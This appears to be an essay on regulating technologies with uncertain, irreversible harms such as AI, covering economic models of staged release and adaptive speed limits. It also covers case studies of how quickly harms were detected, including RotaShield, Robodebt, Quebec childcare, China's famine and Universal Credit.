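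"Faster" here refers to the incentive. An optimist would have adopted a reversible technology everywhere anyway, so the need to learn is a reason to speed up adoption only for a moderately pessimistic planner (between 25% and 39% in the example).

In a magazine article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that AI's unintended consequences are likely to be hard to reverse, and recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. This fits his model, which favours a partial start only in the irreversible case.

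### How good does a laboratory test have to be?

The same example shows when testing is worth the delay. Suppose a test takes one period and catches a harmful technology with probability *λ*. At a 26% chance of harm, waiting for the result is worth 0.9 × [0.74 − 0.78 × (1 − *λ*)]. If use is irreversible, the alternative is a partial start worth 0.12, and waiting is better once the test catches about 22% of harmful technologies. If use is reversible, immediate full adoption is worth 0.63, so the test would have to catch 94% to justify waiting. A test may therefore need to be much more accurate to be worth the delay when a rollout can be undone.

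Gans doubts that tests are good at finding the harms that concern him. Lab learning works best when a product behaves in use as it did in testing, as many drugs and building materials do. It can find direct effects but not equilibrium effects. It may also delay something useful. For instance, a short trial in schools might show that AI makes assessment harder and discourages students, but miss the personal tutoring that develops later. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the argument it published, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it or are very worried about them.

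Learning by doing works less well when warnings come late. In the two-period model, Gans assumes that any warning arrives before the second decision. But a warning can come much later, as the fall in graduate pay did after a tuition subsidy. If adoption takes one year and the warning takes five, wide use will cause harm long before anyone learns of it.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

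Some side effects appear only with many users and after a long time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. In its model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks, because it gains more than society does if the technology is good or suffers less if it is bad.

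They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may grow in each period. The regulator uses the available evidence to work out how far to scale up, taking account of what waiting might reveal, and makes that level the ceiling. The firm pays no tax below the ceiling and may go as slowly as it likes. Good news raises later ceilings. Bad news can keep them where they are, but the ceiling never falls because the technology is irreversible.

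Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when a regulator does not know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants, no other rule gives a better result in the worst case. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator does not, no rule can beat the regulator's own best plan, which is exactly what the ceiling allows. If the firm knows more, it may choose to stay below the ceiling. Any reason strong enough to make a risk-loving firm hold back would also persuade a more cautious society, so the firm's restraint can only help.

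When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to relax the rules may act to bring that about.

*Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), explains why a firm's promise to learn as it goes is not enough. When harms are rare and large, each month without one makes the firm slightly more confident. In Gans's example, society should not use a technology in the final period if the chance of harm is above 25%, but a firm that bears only half the damage would use it up to 50%. If use without harm lowers the estimate from 50% to 40%, the firm has learned something true and has good private reasons to continue, but society would still want it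 to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" and show that, without a hard limit, it can turn even a small difference in attitudes to risk into extremely large losses.

Koh and Sanguanmoo defend preparing for the worst case here because that case is likely, but they do not regard such preparation as a good general guide to policy. A regulator who knew a firm's motives well might do better with another rule. They also leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. A cap on growth requires some measure of a technology's scale, and for AI the number of users, the number of tasks and the power of the model could each give a different result.

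Going slowly also gives time to reduce the damage. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a harmful technology can become safe over time, through safety research or new laws, as long as making it safe is no easier at larger scale. Gans adds that if use is reversible, spending on protection lowers the damage that early use might help to avoid, so a planner who invests more in protection has less reason to speed up adoption in order to learn.

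### Release, test or withdraw

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a choice closer to the one regulators face with a particular product. A developer can release an algorithm to everyone or first release it to a limited group, which they call beta testing. In their model, the developer expects less harm than society does, and the regulator cannot observe how much less.

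A tax equal to the damage, economists' usual remedy for such harms, fails here. If developers pay only after harm occurs, an optimistic one expects to pay little and releases too widely. A disaster may also cost more than the company could pay. A tax charged in advance would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, so they would pretend to be pessimistic. A direct limit on the number of users works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

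The best policy, according to Guerreiro and colleagues, has two stages. If society's own estimate of the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows immediate release. Otherwise, the regulator caps the number of test users, weighing what the test may reveal against the harm it may do, and then approves the algorithm or orders its withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues note that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that firms would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now point to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example.

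Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, takes a more favourable view of liability. He compares two competing technologies whose harms show only through use, and finds that making developers pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting the technologies in advance. But his model assumes that everyone starts with the same estimate of the chance of harm. The choice between liability and testing therefore depends partly on how far developers and regulators disagree about that chance, and they disagree widely about AI.

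The two approaches also treat irreversibility differently. Guerreiro and colleagues represent an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, so a test has no value and the regulator either allows or forbids the algorithm. With the numbers used above, the regulator would forbid it at a 26% chance of harm. Gans would start with a 47% release, because a limited release may still provide evidence on whether to expand it, even if nobody can withdraw it.

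The value of a small test depends on how many users it takes to reveal a harm. Gans assumes that the chance of noticing a harm rises in proportion to use, while Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first few users reveal the most. Their assumption suits harms that affect users one at a time. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a test on 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including a case, and a test on 30,000 has a 95% chance. Neither assumption suits an effect like California's teacher shortage, because the chance of noticing it stays near zero until use is widespread. A small test is then safe but uninformative, and a regulator who takes the absence of observed harm as evidence of safety will approve too much.

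### Rival developers

None of these models of how fast to adopt includes developers racing one another. Gans models one planner and no firms. Koh and Sanguanmoo model one firm, and mention an arms race only as a reason the firm might take too much risk. Guerreiro and colleagues model one developer in one country, and refer readers to other work on international competition.

A developer who holds back keeps society's options open only if rivals hold back too. In the irreversible example with a 20% chance of harm, the planner gives up 31% of the early benefits to limit the lock-in. If a competitor serves the users a careful developer turns away, society is still fully locked in and the careful developer has lost customers. A cap therefore has to cover everyone who can deploy the technology, which is difficult within one country and harder across borders.

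Even under competition, users and governments may adopt AI too slowly if they wait for others to go first. Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2024), in *Gradual Learning from Incremental Actions*, study irreversible adoption by many separate users, each of whom ignores the value to others of the information their own use creates. Frick and Ishii (2024), in *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*, study consumers who see an advantage in waiting for other people's experience. Gans points out that countries may behave in the same way, since each can learn from AI adoption elsewhere and so has less reason to experiment itself. Whether this delay outweighs the excessive haste of developers who ignore the damage to others will vary from one use of AI to another.

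## How were harmful side effects noticed, and how long did it take?

Releasing something to learn about it works only if someone notices the harm while it can still be limited. Somebody has to see a record, recognise it as unusual and pass it to a person with the power to act, and any of these steps can fail. Economists' models represent this process as a probability of noticing. American health officials suspended a vaccine within a year of its launch, but Australian officials kept an automated debt scheme running for more than three years, despite having evidence against it before it began.

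### A reporting system that knew what to look for

In the late 1990s rotavirus, a stomach infection, put about 50,000 American children in hospital and killed about 600,000 children worldwide each year. On 31 August 1998 American regulators licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against it.

The trials had produced a weak warning. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, compared with one of 4,633 infants in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, according to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Because the vaccinated group was more than twice as large, it would have had at least five of the six cases about 39% of the time even if the vaccine had no effect. But three of the five cases in the vaccinated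 group began within a week of a dose.

Health officials decided to watch for intussusception after rotavirus vaccination. The package insert listed it as a possible side effect, and *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a review of the evidence, mentions a search term created for it in the national database of vaccine side effects. Manufacturers must send this database any report of harm they receive, and doctors and parents can also report cases. Nobody actively searches for cases, so the database misses many.

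*Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* describes an investigation in 19 states that began on 27 May 1999, after nine reports of this bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. By 7 July there were 15 reports. Eight of the infants had needed surgery, and one had lost 18 centimetres of bowel, but all recovered.

The 15 cases reported after about 1.5 million doses could have been due to chance. Before the vaccine, hospitals in New York treated 51 of every 100,000 infants a year for the condition. The one-week periods after each dose total about 28,800 infant-years, so about 15 cases would be expected at that rate even if the vaccine had no effect. Only 11 of the reported cases could be included in this comparison, so the vaccine looked safe based on the raw count.

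CDC acted anyway. Doctors report only some of the cases they see, so a count near the expected number could mean that the true number was well above it. CDC also had rates from two places where investigators had searched hospital records. At Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider in northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infants a year, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. In Minnesota it was 292. Neither figure was conclusive, and the Californian one was based on a single child, but all three sources suggested that the rate was higher after vaccination.

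On 16 July 1999, CDC recommended that doctors stop using RotaShield, according to its *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. Pausing vaccination was unlikely to do much harm because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, and more data would arrive before then. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* reports that later studies put the extra risk of intussusception at about one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

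The suspension came ten and a half months after the licence. The first of the 15 infants had fallen ill on 21 November 1998, so the detection lag was at most about six months. The decision was quick, but *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* notes that the withdrawal delayed efforts to control rotavirus worldwide. In places where rotavirus killed many children, a 1-in-10,000 risk of a treatable blockage might have been well worth taking.

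### The arithmetic of rare harms

RotaShield's trials were too small to reliably detect a rare harm. If a harm affects each person independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one case among *n* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people, the chance of at least one case among the trials' 10,054 vaccinated infants was 63%, which left a 37% chance of no cases caused by the vaccine.

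For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, *n* must be about 3 ÷ *p*, which gives the 30,000 users in the earlier chatbot example. The same shortcut, known as the rule of three, shows that if 1,000 people use a product and none is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

One case is weak evidence that a product causes harm if the harm also occurs without it. A common approximation is that a trial with two equal groups needs 7.85 × (*r*₀ + *r*₁) ÷ (*r*₁ − *r*₀)² people in each, where *r*₀ is the rate of harm without the product and *r*₁ the rate with it. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Over a year, about 5.1 infants in 10,000 would have a bowel blockage without the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield and 6.1 with it. At those rates, a trial would need about 880,000 infants in each group.

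Researchers need fewer infants if they know when to look. If they count only the blockages that occur in the week after each of the three doses, the background rate falls to about 0.3 per 10,000. If all the extra cases occur in those weeks, about 125,000 infants per group are enough, one-seventh as many. Naming the illness in advance also helps, because researchers who check a harmless vaccine against 100 illnesses at the 5% significance level should expect about five false alarms.

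Even large trials miss the rarest harms. Extensive safety trials of two later rotavirus vaccines found no risk comparable to RotaShield's, but monitoring after their release found one or two extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants, according to *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024*. A trial would need to vaccinate between 150,000 and 300,000 infants to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such case.

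### A survey that happened to ask

In September 1997 the Canadian province of Quebec began offering childcare for five dollars a day, whether or not parents worked. The program covered four-year-olds first, then three-year-olds from 1998, two-year-olds from 1999, and all younger children from 2000.

Canada already had a national survey that had followed thousands of children since 1994. Every two years, interviewers asked parents about hyperactivity, anxiety, aggression, social skills and illness, among other things. A database of individual reports would have been little use for finding harm to children's behaviour, because many toddlers are aggressive and nobody can tell by examining one child whether childcare is the reason.

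In *Universal Childcare, Maternal Labor Supply, and Family Well-Being* (2005), Baker, Gruber and Milligan used these answers to compare provinces. They calculated how much the answers for children under five in Quebec changed between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s, then subtracted the change for children in the rest of Canada. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes long-standing differences between provinces and trends that affect the whole country, but not the effects of anything else that changed only in Quebec in those years. A staged rollout, like that of Universal Credit, Britain's merged welfare benefit, can provide such a comparison by design.

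The programme was working by the measures its planners cared about. Compared with the rest of Canada, the share of young children in childcare rose by 14.7 percentage points from 41.5%, and the share of mothers in work rose by 7.7 points from 53%. About a third of the increase in childcare came from families who had probably used informal care before. But Quebec's parents reported more hyperactivity, inattention, aggression and illness in their children, and poorer motor and social skills. Their answers about themselves showed more hostile and less consistent parenting, and worse health.

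These were parents' own judgements, and Baker and colleagues could not rule out that children were only going through a difficult adjustment. Their follow-up, *The Long-Run Impacts of a Universal Child Care Program* (2019), makes that explanation less likely. The behavioural effects lasted into school age, and the cohorts with more access to childcare went on to have worse health, lower life satisfaction and higher crime rates.

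The 2005 estimates are averages for all young children in two-parent families, including those who never went to childcare, so they do not show which children the programme harmed. Baker and colleagues left out single-parent families because other welfare reforms had changed those families' incomes at the same time. The results therefore cannot show whether the programme helped children of single parents, who are often poorer and might gain more from good care.

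Defenders of the system blame poor care outside Quebec's non-profit early childhood centres, which they say benefit children of all income groups but have room for only a third of children. *Is Quebec a model of high quality affordable care* (2023), a brief from the Canadian think tank Cardus, counters that parents still rely on other providers because they cannot get places in the centres. If the defenders are right, the fault lies in how Quebec expanded childcare rather than in childcare itself, a distinction that matters to a government deciding what to repair. Baker and colleagues found no sign that measured quality fell in Quebec relative to the rest of Canada, but the survey lacked the staffing data needed to compare care before and after the reform.

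Mothers' gains also appear to have lasted. *Investing in Mothers*, a newer paper by Baker and colleagues, finds higher employment and earnings among mothers long after their children had left childcare.

The first paper on how Quebec's childcare programme affected children's behaviour appeared in December 2005, more than eight years after the launch. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because the number of regulated places grew by only about 4% in 1998 and didn't begin to rise quickly until 1999. Researchers therefore couldn't have detected much of an effect before the interviews of 2000–01. Publication took about five more years. The economists were free to publish whatever they found, but they had no power over the programme, and Quebec kept it.

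### Complaints, an ombudsman and the courts

Australia bases welfare payments on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments by comparing the income people had declared with annual figures from the tax office. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the department spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, which was often recorded as the whole year.

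Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging her earnings over the year gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, so benefits she was fully entitled to are wrongly treated as a debt.

Officials had previously used such discrepancies only as a reason to investigate, and had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand. The government now planned 866,857 reviews, mostly automated. It expected these reviews to provide most of the savings from a package worth $1.7 billion over five years.

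The clearest warnings came before the launch. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The same year, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand. Just over 95% of the averaged debts differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging.

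The pilots were another warning. Only about 40% of people responded to the department in 2015, so officials could expect averaging to decide most cases. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the official inquiry's overview, the department expanded in September 2016 from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week without properly evaluating the pilots. It had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online, which saved money but also cut off a source of complaints.

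By December 2016 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the country's main federation of welfare charities had written to the minister explaining why averaging produced them. In late January 2017 the department's own figures showed that 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The department paused the scheme that month to fix some of its faults, then resumed it.

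The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was one of several institutions that might have stopped the scheme. He reported in April 2017 that its rules accurately reflected the law, but he had relied on explanations from the departments. His report made matters worse, because ministers and officials cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet submission in 2015.

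A tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly cancelled debts, ruling that an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal to get a ruling at a higher level, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so few people learned of them. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but officials never asked for a final version.

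Two people then took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first person's debt as zero, which avoided a ruling. But while preparing for that case, government lawyers suggested consulting the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. The Solicitor-General concluded in September that averages alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone, and the court soon declared that they were not enough. The government later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion.

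That was more than three years after the full launch and five years after the first legal advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended creating a body to audit automated decisions, publishing significant tribunal rulings and legally requiring departments to help the Ombudsman. The Australian Government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. These three measures would mainly help information reach people who can use it, since there had always been signs of problems with Robodebt.

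### Officials who graded their own harvests

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years by moving millions of peasants from farms into communes, steelmaking and cities. Local officials competed to report record harvests. On 8 June a commune in Henan province claimed 2,015 *jin* of wheat per *mu*, about 15 tonnes a hectare. By September Guangdong province was claiming an impossible yield of about 450 tonnes of rice a hectare.

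*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) shows that all 22 provinces in its data exaggerated the 1958 harvest, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong). Beijing knew that officials exaggerated but did not realise by how much. In November 1958, even after allowing for inflated reports, the vice-premier for agriculture told Mao that the country had harvested at least 375 million tonnes of grain, when the true figure was about 200 million.

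The false figures led the government to believe it had a surplus, so it cut the area sown with grain by about 10% in 1959, took more grain from the countryside and exported a record 4.2 million tonnes. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people that year and 10 million in 1960. Estimates of the total death toll are very uncertain. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million.

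Almost every independent source of information had disappeared. The state had closed private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers printed propaganda, officials staged what visiting leaders saw, and local statistical offices answered to the leaders whose results they measured. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial directors to report whatever pleased their superiors but to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them. After the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the false reports in 1959, Mao purged him, and officials became even more afraid to tell the truth.

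To test who knew about the famine, Fan and colleagues compared Beijing's decisions about how much grain to take from each province with provincial officials' decisions about how much to sell back to hungry peasants. From 1959 or earlier, officials in provinces with worse famine sold back more grain, but Beijing did not begin to take less from those provinces until 1961. They conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine while Beijing was largely unaware of it.

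That inference is open to doubt, because a government that knew people were starving but cared more about industry might have moved grain in the same way. The smaller area sown in 1959 is better evidence of ignorance, since even a ruthless government has little reason to plant less during a famine it knows about. But officials made that decision based on the 1958 figures, so it is weaker evidence of what they knew in 1960. A few reports of shortages did reach Beijing in 1959. The leadership told local officials to deal with the shortages, and a few months later the same officials reported that they had.

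Meng and colleagues put more weight on the procurement system, which could not adjust quickly when harvests fell. Fan and colleagues reply that Beijing had reduced its demands on flooded provinces in 1954 and 1956. But a flood is much harder to hide than a poor harvest. The two explanations are also compatible, because rigid quotas do the most damage when officials base them on false figures.

In October 1960, Mao learned of mass deaths in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan. He sent colleagues to investigate and asked his bodyguards to report on their home villages. Nationwide relief began in early 1961, about two years after the famine started, and deaths fell to about 2 million that year.

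### What made detection fast or slow

One harm was noticed sooner than the other partly because it was easier to detect. A blocked bowel appears within days and shows on an X-ray, while a change in children's behaviour may take years to measure, so even an excellent reporting system could not have found Quebec's problem in ten months.

Deciding in advance which harm to look for still helped a great deal. Staff could search the vaccine database for one condition, whereas Australian officials tracked savings and China's leaders tracked output. However, this approach can find only harms that somebody has already thought of. Quebec's survey was slower, but its broad questions covered effects the programme's planners had not been aiming for.

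Noticing a harmful side effect also requires a normal rate to compare against. New York's hospital records and Canada's other provinces supplied one independently of the people running the interventions. China had abolished the market price of grain, which was its nearest equivalent.

An investigator's independence depends partly on who supplies its information. Australia's Ombudsman was formally independent but relied on the departments' documents and explanations. The CDC had access to hospital records that RotaShield's manufacturer did not control. It was less independent of the vaccination programme, since its own advisory committee had recommended the vaccine, but it had no product to defend and could reverse that advice. Independence is also a concern with AI, because developers do much of the monitoring of their own systems.

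Authority to act probably mattered most in Australia. The tribunal could cancel a debt but could not end the scheme, while CDC could recommend halting vaccination based on evidence it described as inconclusive. If CDC had waited for proof, many more doses would have been given in the next rotavirus season.

| Case | Launch | First usable signal | Action | Launch to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield | August 1998 | Reports of bowel obstruction, by May 1999 | Suspended in July 1999 | 10½ months |
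| Quebec childcare | September 1997 | Survey interviews of 2000–01, published analysis in 2005 | Programme continued | None |
| Robodebt | September 2016, after pilots from 2015 | Legal advice and error analysis, 2014 | Debts based only on averaging ended in November 2019 | 3 years 2 months |
| Great Leap Forward | 1958 | Local reports of grain shortages, 1959 | Nationwide relief from early 1961 | About 3 years |

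## What did staged rollouts reveal, and what did they miss?

When an intervention is introduced in stages, people in the later stages can avoid a harm that is discovered in time, and they can serve as a comparison group until their turn comes. A gradual rollout does not guarantee either benefit. PROGRESA, a Mexican poverty programme, and Universal Credit, a British welfare reform, were both introduced gradually, but only the Mexican planners designed part of the rollout as an experiment.

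### Mexico's waiting villages

In 1997 Mexico began paying cash to mothers in poor rural families if their children attended school at least 85% of the time and the family kept its health clinic appointments. The average payment equalled about a fifth of what a family had been spending. The government could not start everywhere at once because its budget was limited and it first had to check that each village had access to a school and a clinic.

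The planners used this delay to run an experiment. They randomly chose 320 of 506 villages in seven states to start early and left the other 186 to wait until about December 1999. Researchers surveyed about 24,000 households across both groups from November 1997 to November 1999.

The waiting villages allowed researchers to separate the programme's effects from other changes in rural Mexico. Clinics in both kinds of area averaged the same number of visits in January 1996, but visits grew faster in 1998 where families were receiving the money. *PROGRESA and Its Impacts on the Welfare of Rural Households in Mexico* (Skoufias, 2005) reports that enrolment among children entering secondary school rose by more than 20% for girls and 10% for boys. Children aged one to five were ill 12% less often, toddlers grew about a centimetre more per year, and median spending on food was 13% higher than in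 the waiting villages.

The experiment also revealed two disappointments that enrolment figures alone would have hidden. Children in the programme did no better on achievement tests, and the money had little effect on primary schooling, where 93% of children were already enrolled. After the opposition won the 2000 election, the new government kept the programme, renamed it Oportunidades, extended the grants to senior high school and added bonuses for completing a grade. Skoufias gives the evaluation much of the credit for these decisions. He led the evaluation, so he is not a neutral judge, but the changes match its findings.

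The experiment was much less useful as a safety check, because officials expanded the programme nationally without waiting for the results. The evaluators delivered their first report in November 1998. By the end of that year the programme had enrolled about 1.9 million families, nearly three-quarters of the 2.6 million it would reach by early 2000. If the evaluators had found a serious harm, most of these families would already have been enrolled.

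Some effects were also too rare or too slow to detect with 506 villages and a wait of about a year and a half. Barham (2005), in *Providing a Healthier Start to Life*, notes that the sample was too small to study infant mortality. Researchers who later compared young children's growth in the two original groups found no difference, possibly because children in the waiting villages had caught up once their families were paid. They did find gains when they used a new set of comparison villages, added in 2003. The experiment also could not measure effects on the rest of the country, which paid for the programme partly through cuts to food subsidies.

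### Universal Credit, one jobcentre at a time

In 2010 the British government announced that a single monthly payment, Universal Credit, would replace six benefits for working-age people on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions planned to move everyone onto it by October 2017. It started in April 2013 with simple cases, mainly single unemployed adults without children. In May 2016 it began opening a fuller online version to claimants of all kinds, adding 5 to 10 jobcentres a month at first and about 55 a month from October 2017.

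By March 2018 Universal Credit had 815,000 claimants, about 10% of the eventual number, according to *Rolling out Universal Credit* (2018) by the National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament. Most had made a new claim or had a change in circumstances, such as losing a job. The Department for Work and Pensions planned to wait until 2019 to start moving people whose circumstances had not changed onto Universal Credit.

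The department called its approach "test and learn", but it learned much more about its software than about what was happening to claimants. Staff sent in more than 1,500 comments in April 2018 alone, and complaints from landlords led to a website where they could confirm a tenant's rent.

The department measured late payment better than any other problem. In January 2017 it paid only 55% of new claims in full and on time. By September the figure was about 74%, which the department considered good enough to speed up the rollout. By March 2018 the share paid in full and on time had risen to 79%, but the number of late or incomplete payments had doubled, from about 7,000 a month in September to about 15,000, because many more people were claiming. Of the claims not paid in full and on time between January and October 2017, a fifth waited almost five months or more for full payment.

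The department had also set a target of running each claim for £603 by the time it accelerated the rollout. It missed the target and accelerated anyway. The target could have worked as a stopping rule if someone had enforced it.

Even claimants whose payments arrived on time had to wait up to six weeks for the first one, and many fell behind with their rent. The department studied the tenants of one housing association and found that arrears rose steeply during the wait and levelled off 10 to 12 weeks after the claim. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Newcastle City Council's director of resources told MPs that the rent owed by about 4,500 council tenants had risen from around £1 million before they moved to Universal Credit to £2.1 million.

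At the same hearing, the Trussell Trust, a charity that runs food banks, said that food bank use had risen by 52% in areas where the full version had been in place for at least a year, compared with 13% in areas that had had it for less than three months or not at all. The charity wanted the policy changed, and its comparison did not account for other differences between areas. But the National Audit Office also found that food bank use grew faster after the rollout in three of the four areas it visited and had data for, although use had already been rising.

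The department did not accept that Universal Credit caused hardship, because new claimants could ask for an advance. But an advance is a loan, which the department recovers from later benefits. By February 2018 about 60% of new claimants were taking one, and in a survey the department published that June, four in ten claimants reported financial difficulties. The auditors could not tell how many people were in serious trouble, because the department had no systematic way of collecting evidence from councils, landlords and charities. Officials told them that in some cases "the anecdote is stronger than the management information", which the department itself was responsible for producing.

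The department also lost the comparison groups it needed. An early evaluation in 94 jobcentres found that people on Universal Credit were four percentage points more likely to work at some point in their first six months than similar people on the old unemployment benefit. But its sample was 27,000 single unemployed people without children, or 0.32% of the expected caseload, and the early jobcentres had spent more on each claimant. The department had promised similar evaluations for families and for couples without children by December 2016. It never completed them, and later concluded that it could not extend the method because people still on the old benefits were being moved to the full version. Both the department and the National Audit Office doubted that anyone could ever measure whether the reform had put 200,000 more people into work, which was its largest expected benefit.

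In the Budget of November 2017, the government abolished an initial seven-day waiting period, which cut the standard wait for a first payment to five weeks, starting in February 2018. It also doubled the maximum advance and gave people longer to repay it. From April 2018, people moving from Housing Benefit kept that benefit for an extra two weeks.

The government also slowed the rollout several times, and by June 2018 it had postponed completion to March 2023. But it did so mostly to allow for policy changes, not because harm had exceeded a preset limit. When ministers announced the shorter wait, the full version had been running for 18 months, and the rollout had accelerated only the month before.

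### What the phasing revealed years later

Universal Credit's gradual rollout revealed more than its managers had designed it to. The order in which areas received it seems to have depended on administrative convenience, and researchers found no sign that it depended on local health or employment. They could therefore compare areas that already had Universal Credit with areas that did not yet have it.

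Marimpi, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating population mental health effects of the rollout of Universal Credit*, used survey data on 29,528 working-age people followed between 2009 and 2019. Mental health scores on a standard questionnaire fell by 0.70 points, or 1.5%, among people on Universal Credit or the benefits it was replacing. The fall was larger in the first year, at 1.01 points. They estimate that 111,954 more people had depression or anxiety as a result, of whom 27,115 may have been ill enough for a clinical diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval for the larger figure is wide, from about 35,000 to 183,000.

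A second, much larger study asked about well-being instead of symptoms. Baxter, Tindall and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of the Universal Credit welfare reform on well-being*, analysed 245,658 survey responses from people in low-income households. After the local rollout, average life satisfaction fell by 0.06 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Only 9.4% of these people said they were receiving Universal Credit. If the whole effect fell on them, they lost about 0.66 points on average, more than the average fall at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. If their relatives or neighbours suffered too, the loss per claimant was smaller.

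The first statistically clear fall in life satisfaction came in the third quarter after the rollout reached an area. An analyst could in principle have noticed it while many areas were still waiting, although an estimate based on the first few areas would have been much less precise. Nobody with power over the schedule appears to have been looking. One of the earliest studies of this kind, by Sophie Wickham and others, appeared in 2020, after the full version had reached every jobcentre.

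The largest estimate comes from medical records. In *The health and economic costs of welfare reform*, Amo-Agyei, Munford and colleagues (2026) compared 32,844 small areas of England between 2011 and 2018. They estimate that the rollout led to about 113,742 additional cases of diagnosed depression and 1.29 million additional antidepressant prescriptions a year by 2018. Their figures cover everyone in an area, including people who never claimed.

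Amo-Agyei and colleagues suggest that the harm spread well beyond claimants, because their estimate is about four times the 27,115 cases that Marimpi and colleagues thought might meet the threshold for diagnosis. This comparison is weak because the two studies measured illness differently, and Marimpi and colleagues' wider count, 111,954 people with depression or anxiety, is almost the same as Amo-Agyei and colleagues' estimate. Diagnoses can also rise because more people see a doctor. It is fairly well established that the rollout harmed mental health, since three studies using different data found this, but how much of the harm reached non-claimants remains uncertain.

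### Varying the share of people treated

Comparing people who have an intervention with people who are waiting for it is misleading if one group gains at the other's expense. For example, a person who gets help finding a job may take a vacancy that somebody else would have filled. Researchers can measure this effect with randomised saturation, a design in which they randomly choose what share of people in each area will receive the intervention, and then which people will receive it.

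Suppose that in cities without a programme, 20% of job-seekers find steady work. In cities where a programme helps half of the job-seekers, 23% of those helped and 18% of the others find steady work. An ordinary trial in one of these cities would show a gain of 5 percentage points. Compared with job-seekers in cities without the programme, those helped gained 3 points and the others lost 2. Since the two groups are the same size, the average gain is half a point, one-tenth of the trial's estimate.

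The same calculation works for any share. Let *s* be the share of people treated in an area, *T* the average result for those people, *U* the average for untreated people in the same area, and *U*₀ the average in areas with no programme. An ordinary trial measures *T* − *U*. The effect on people left out is *U* − *U*₀, and the net effect per eligible person is *sT* + (1 − *s*)*U* − *U*₀. Measuring *U*₀ requires areas with no programme, so a trial that treats some people in every area cannot measure the last two quantities.

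Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, tested job-placement help for young, educated job-seekers in France. They randomly set the share of eligible job-seekers offered help in each of 235 local labour markets at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After eight months, unemployed people who had been offered the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who had not. But the gains did not last, and they came partly at the expense of eligible job-seekers who got no help. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

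The displacement was worst where jobs were scarce and where job-seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. This is a problem because governments are most likely to offer such help when jobs are scarce. An ordinary trial that ended after eight months would have looked like a success and might have led to a national programme.

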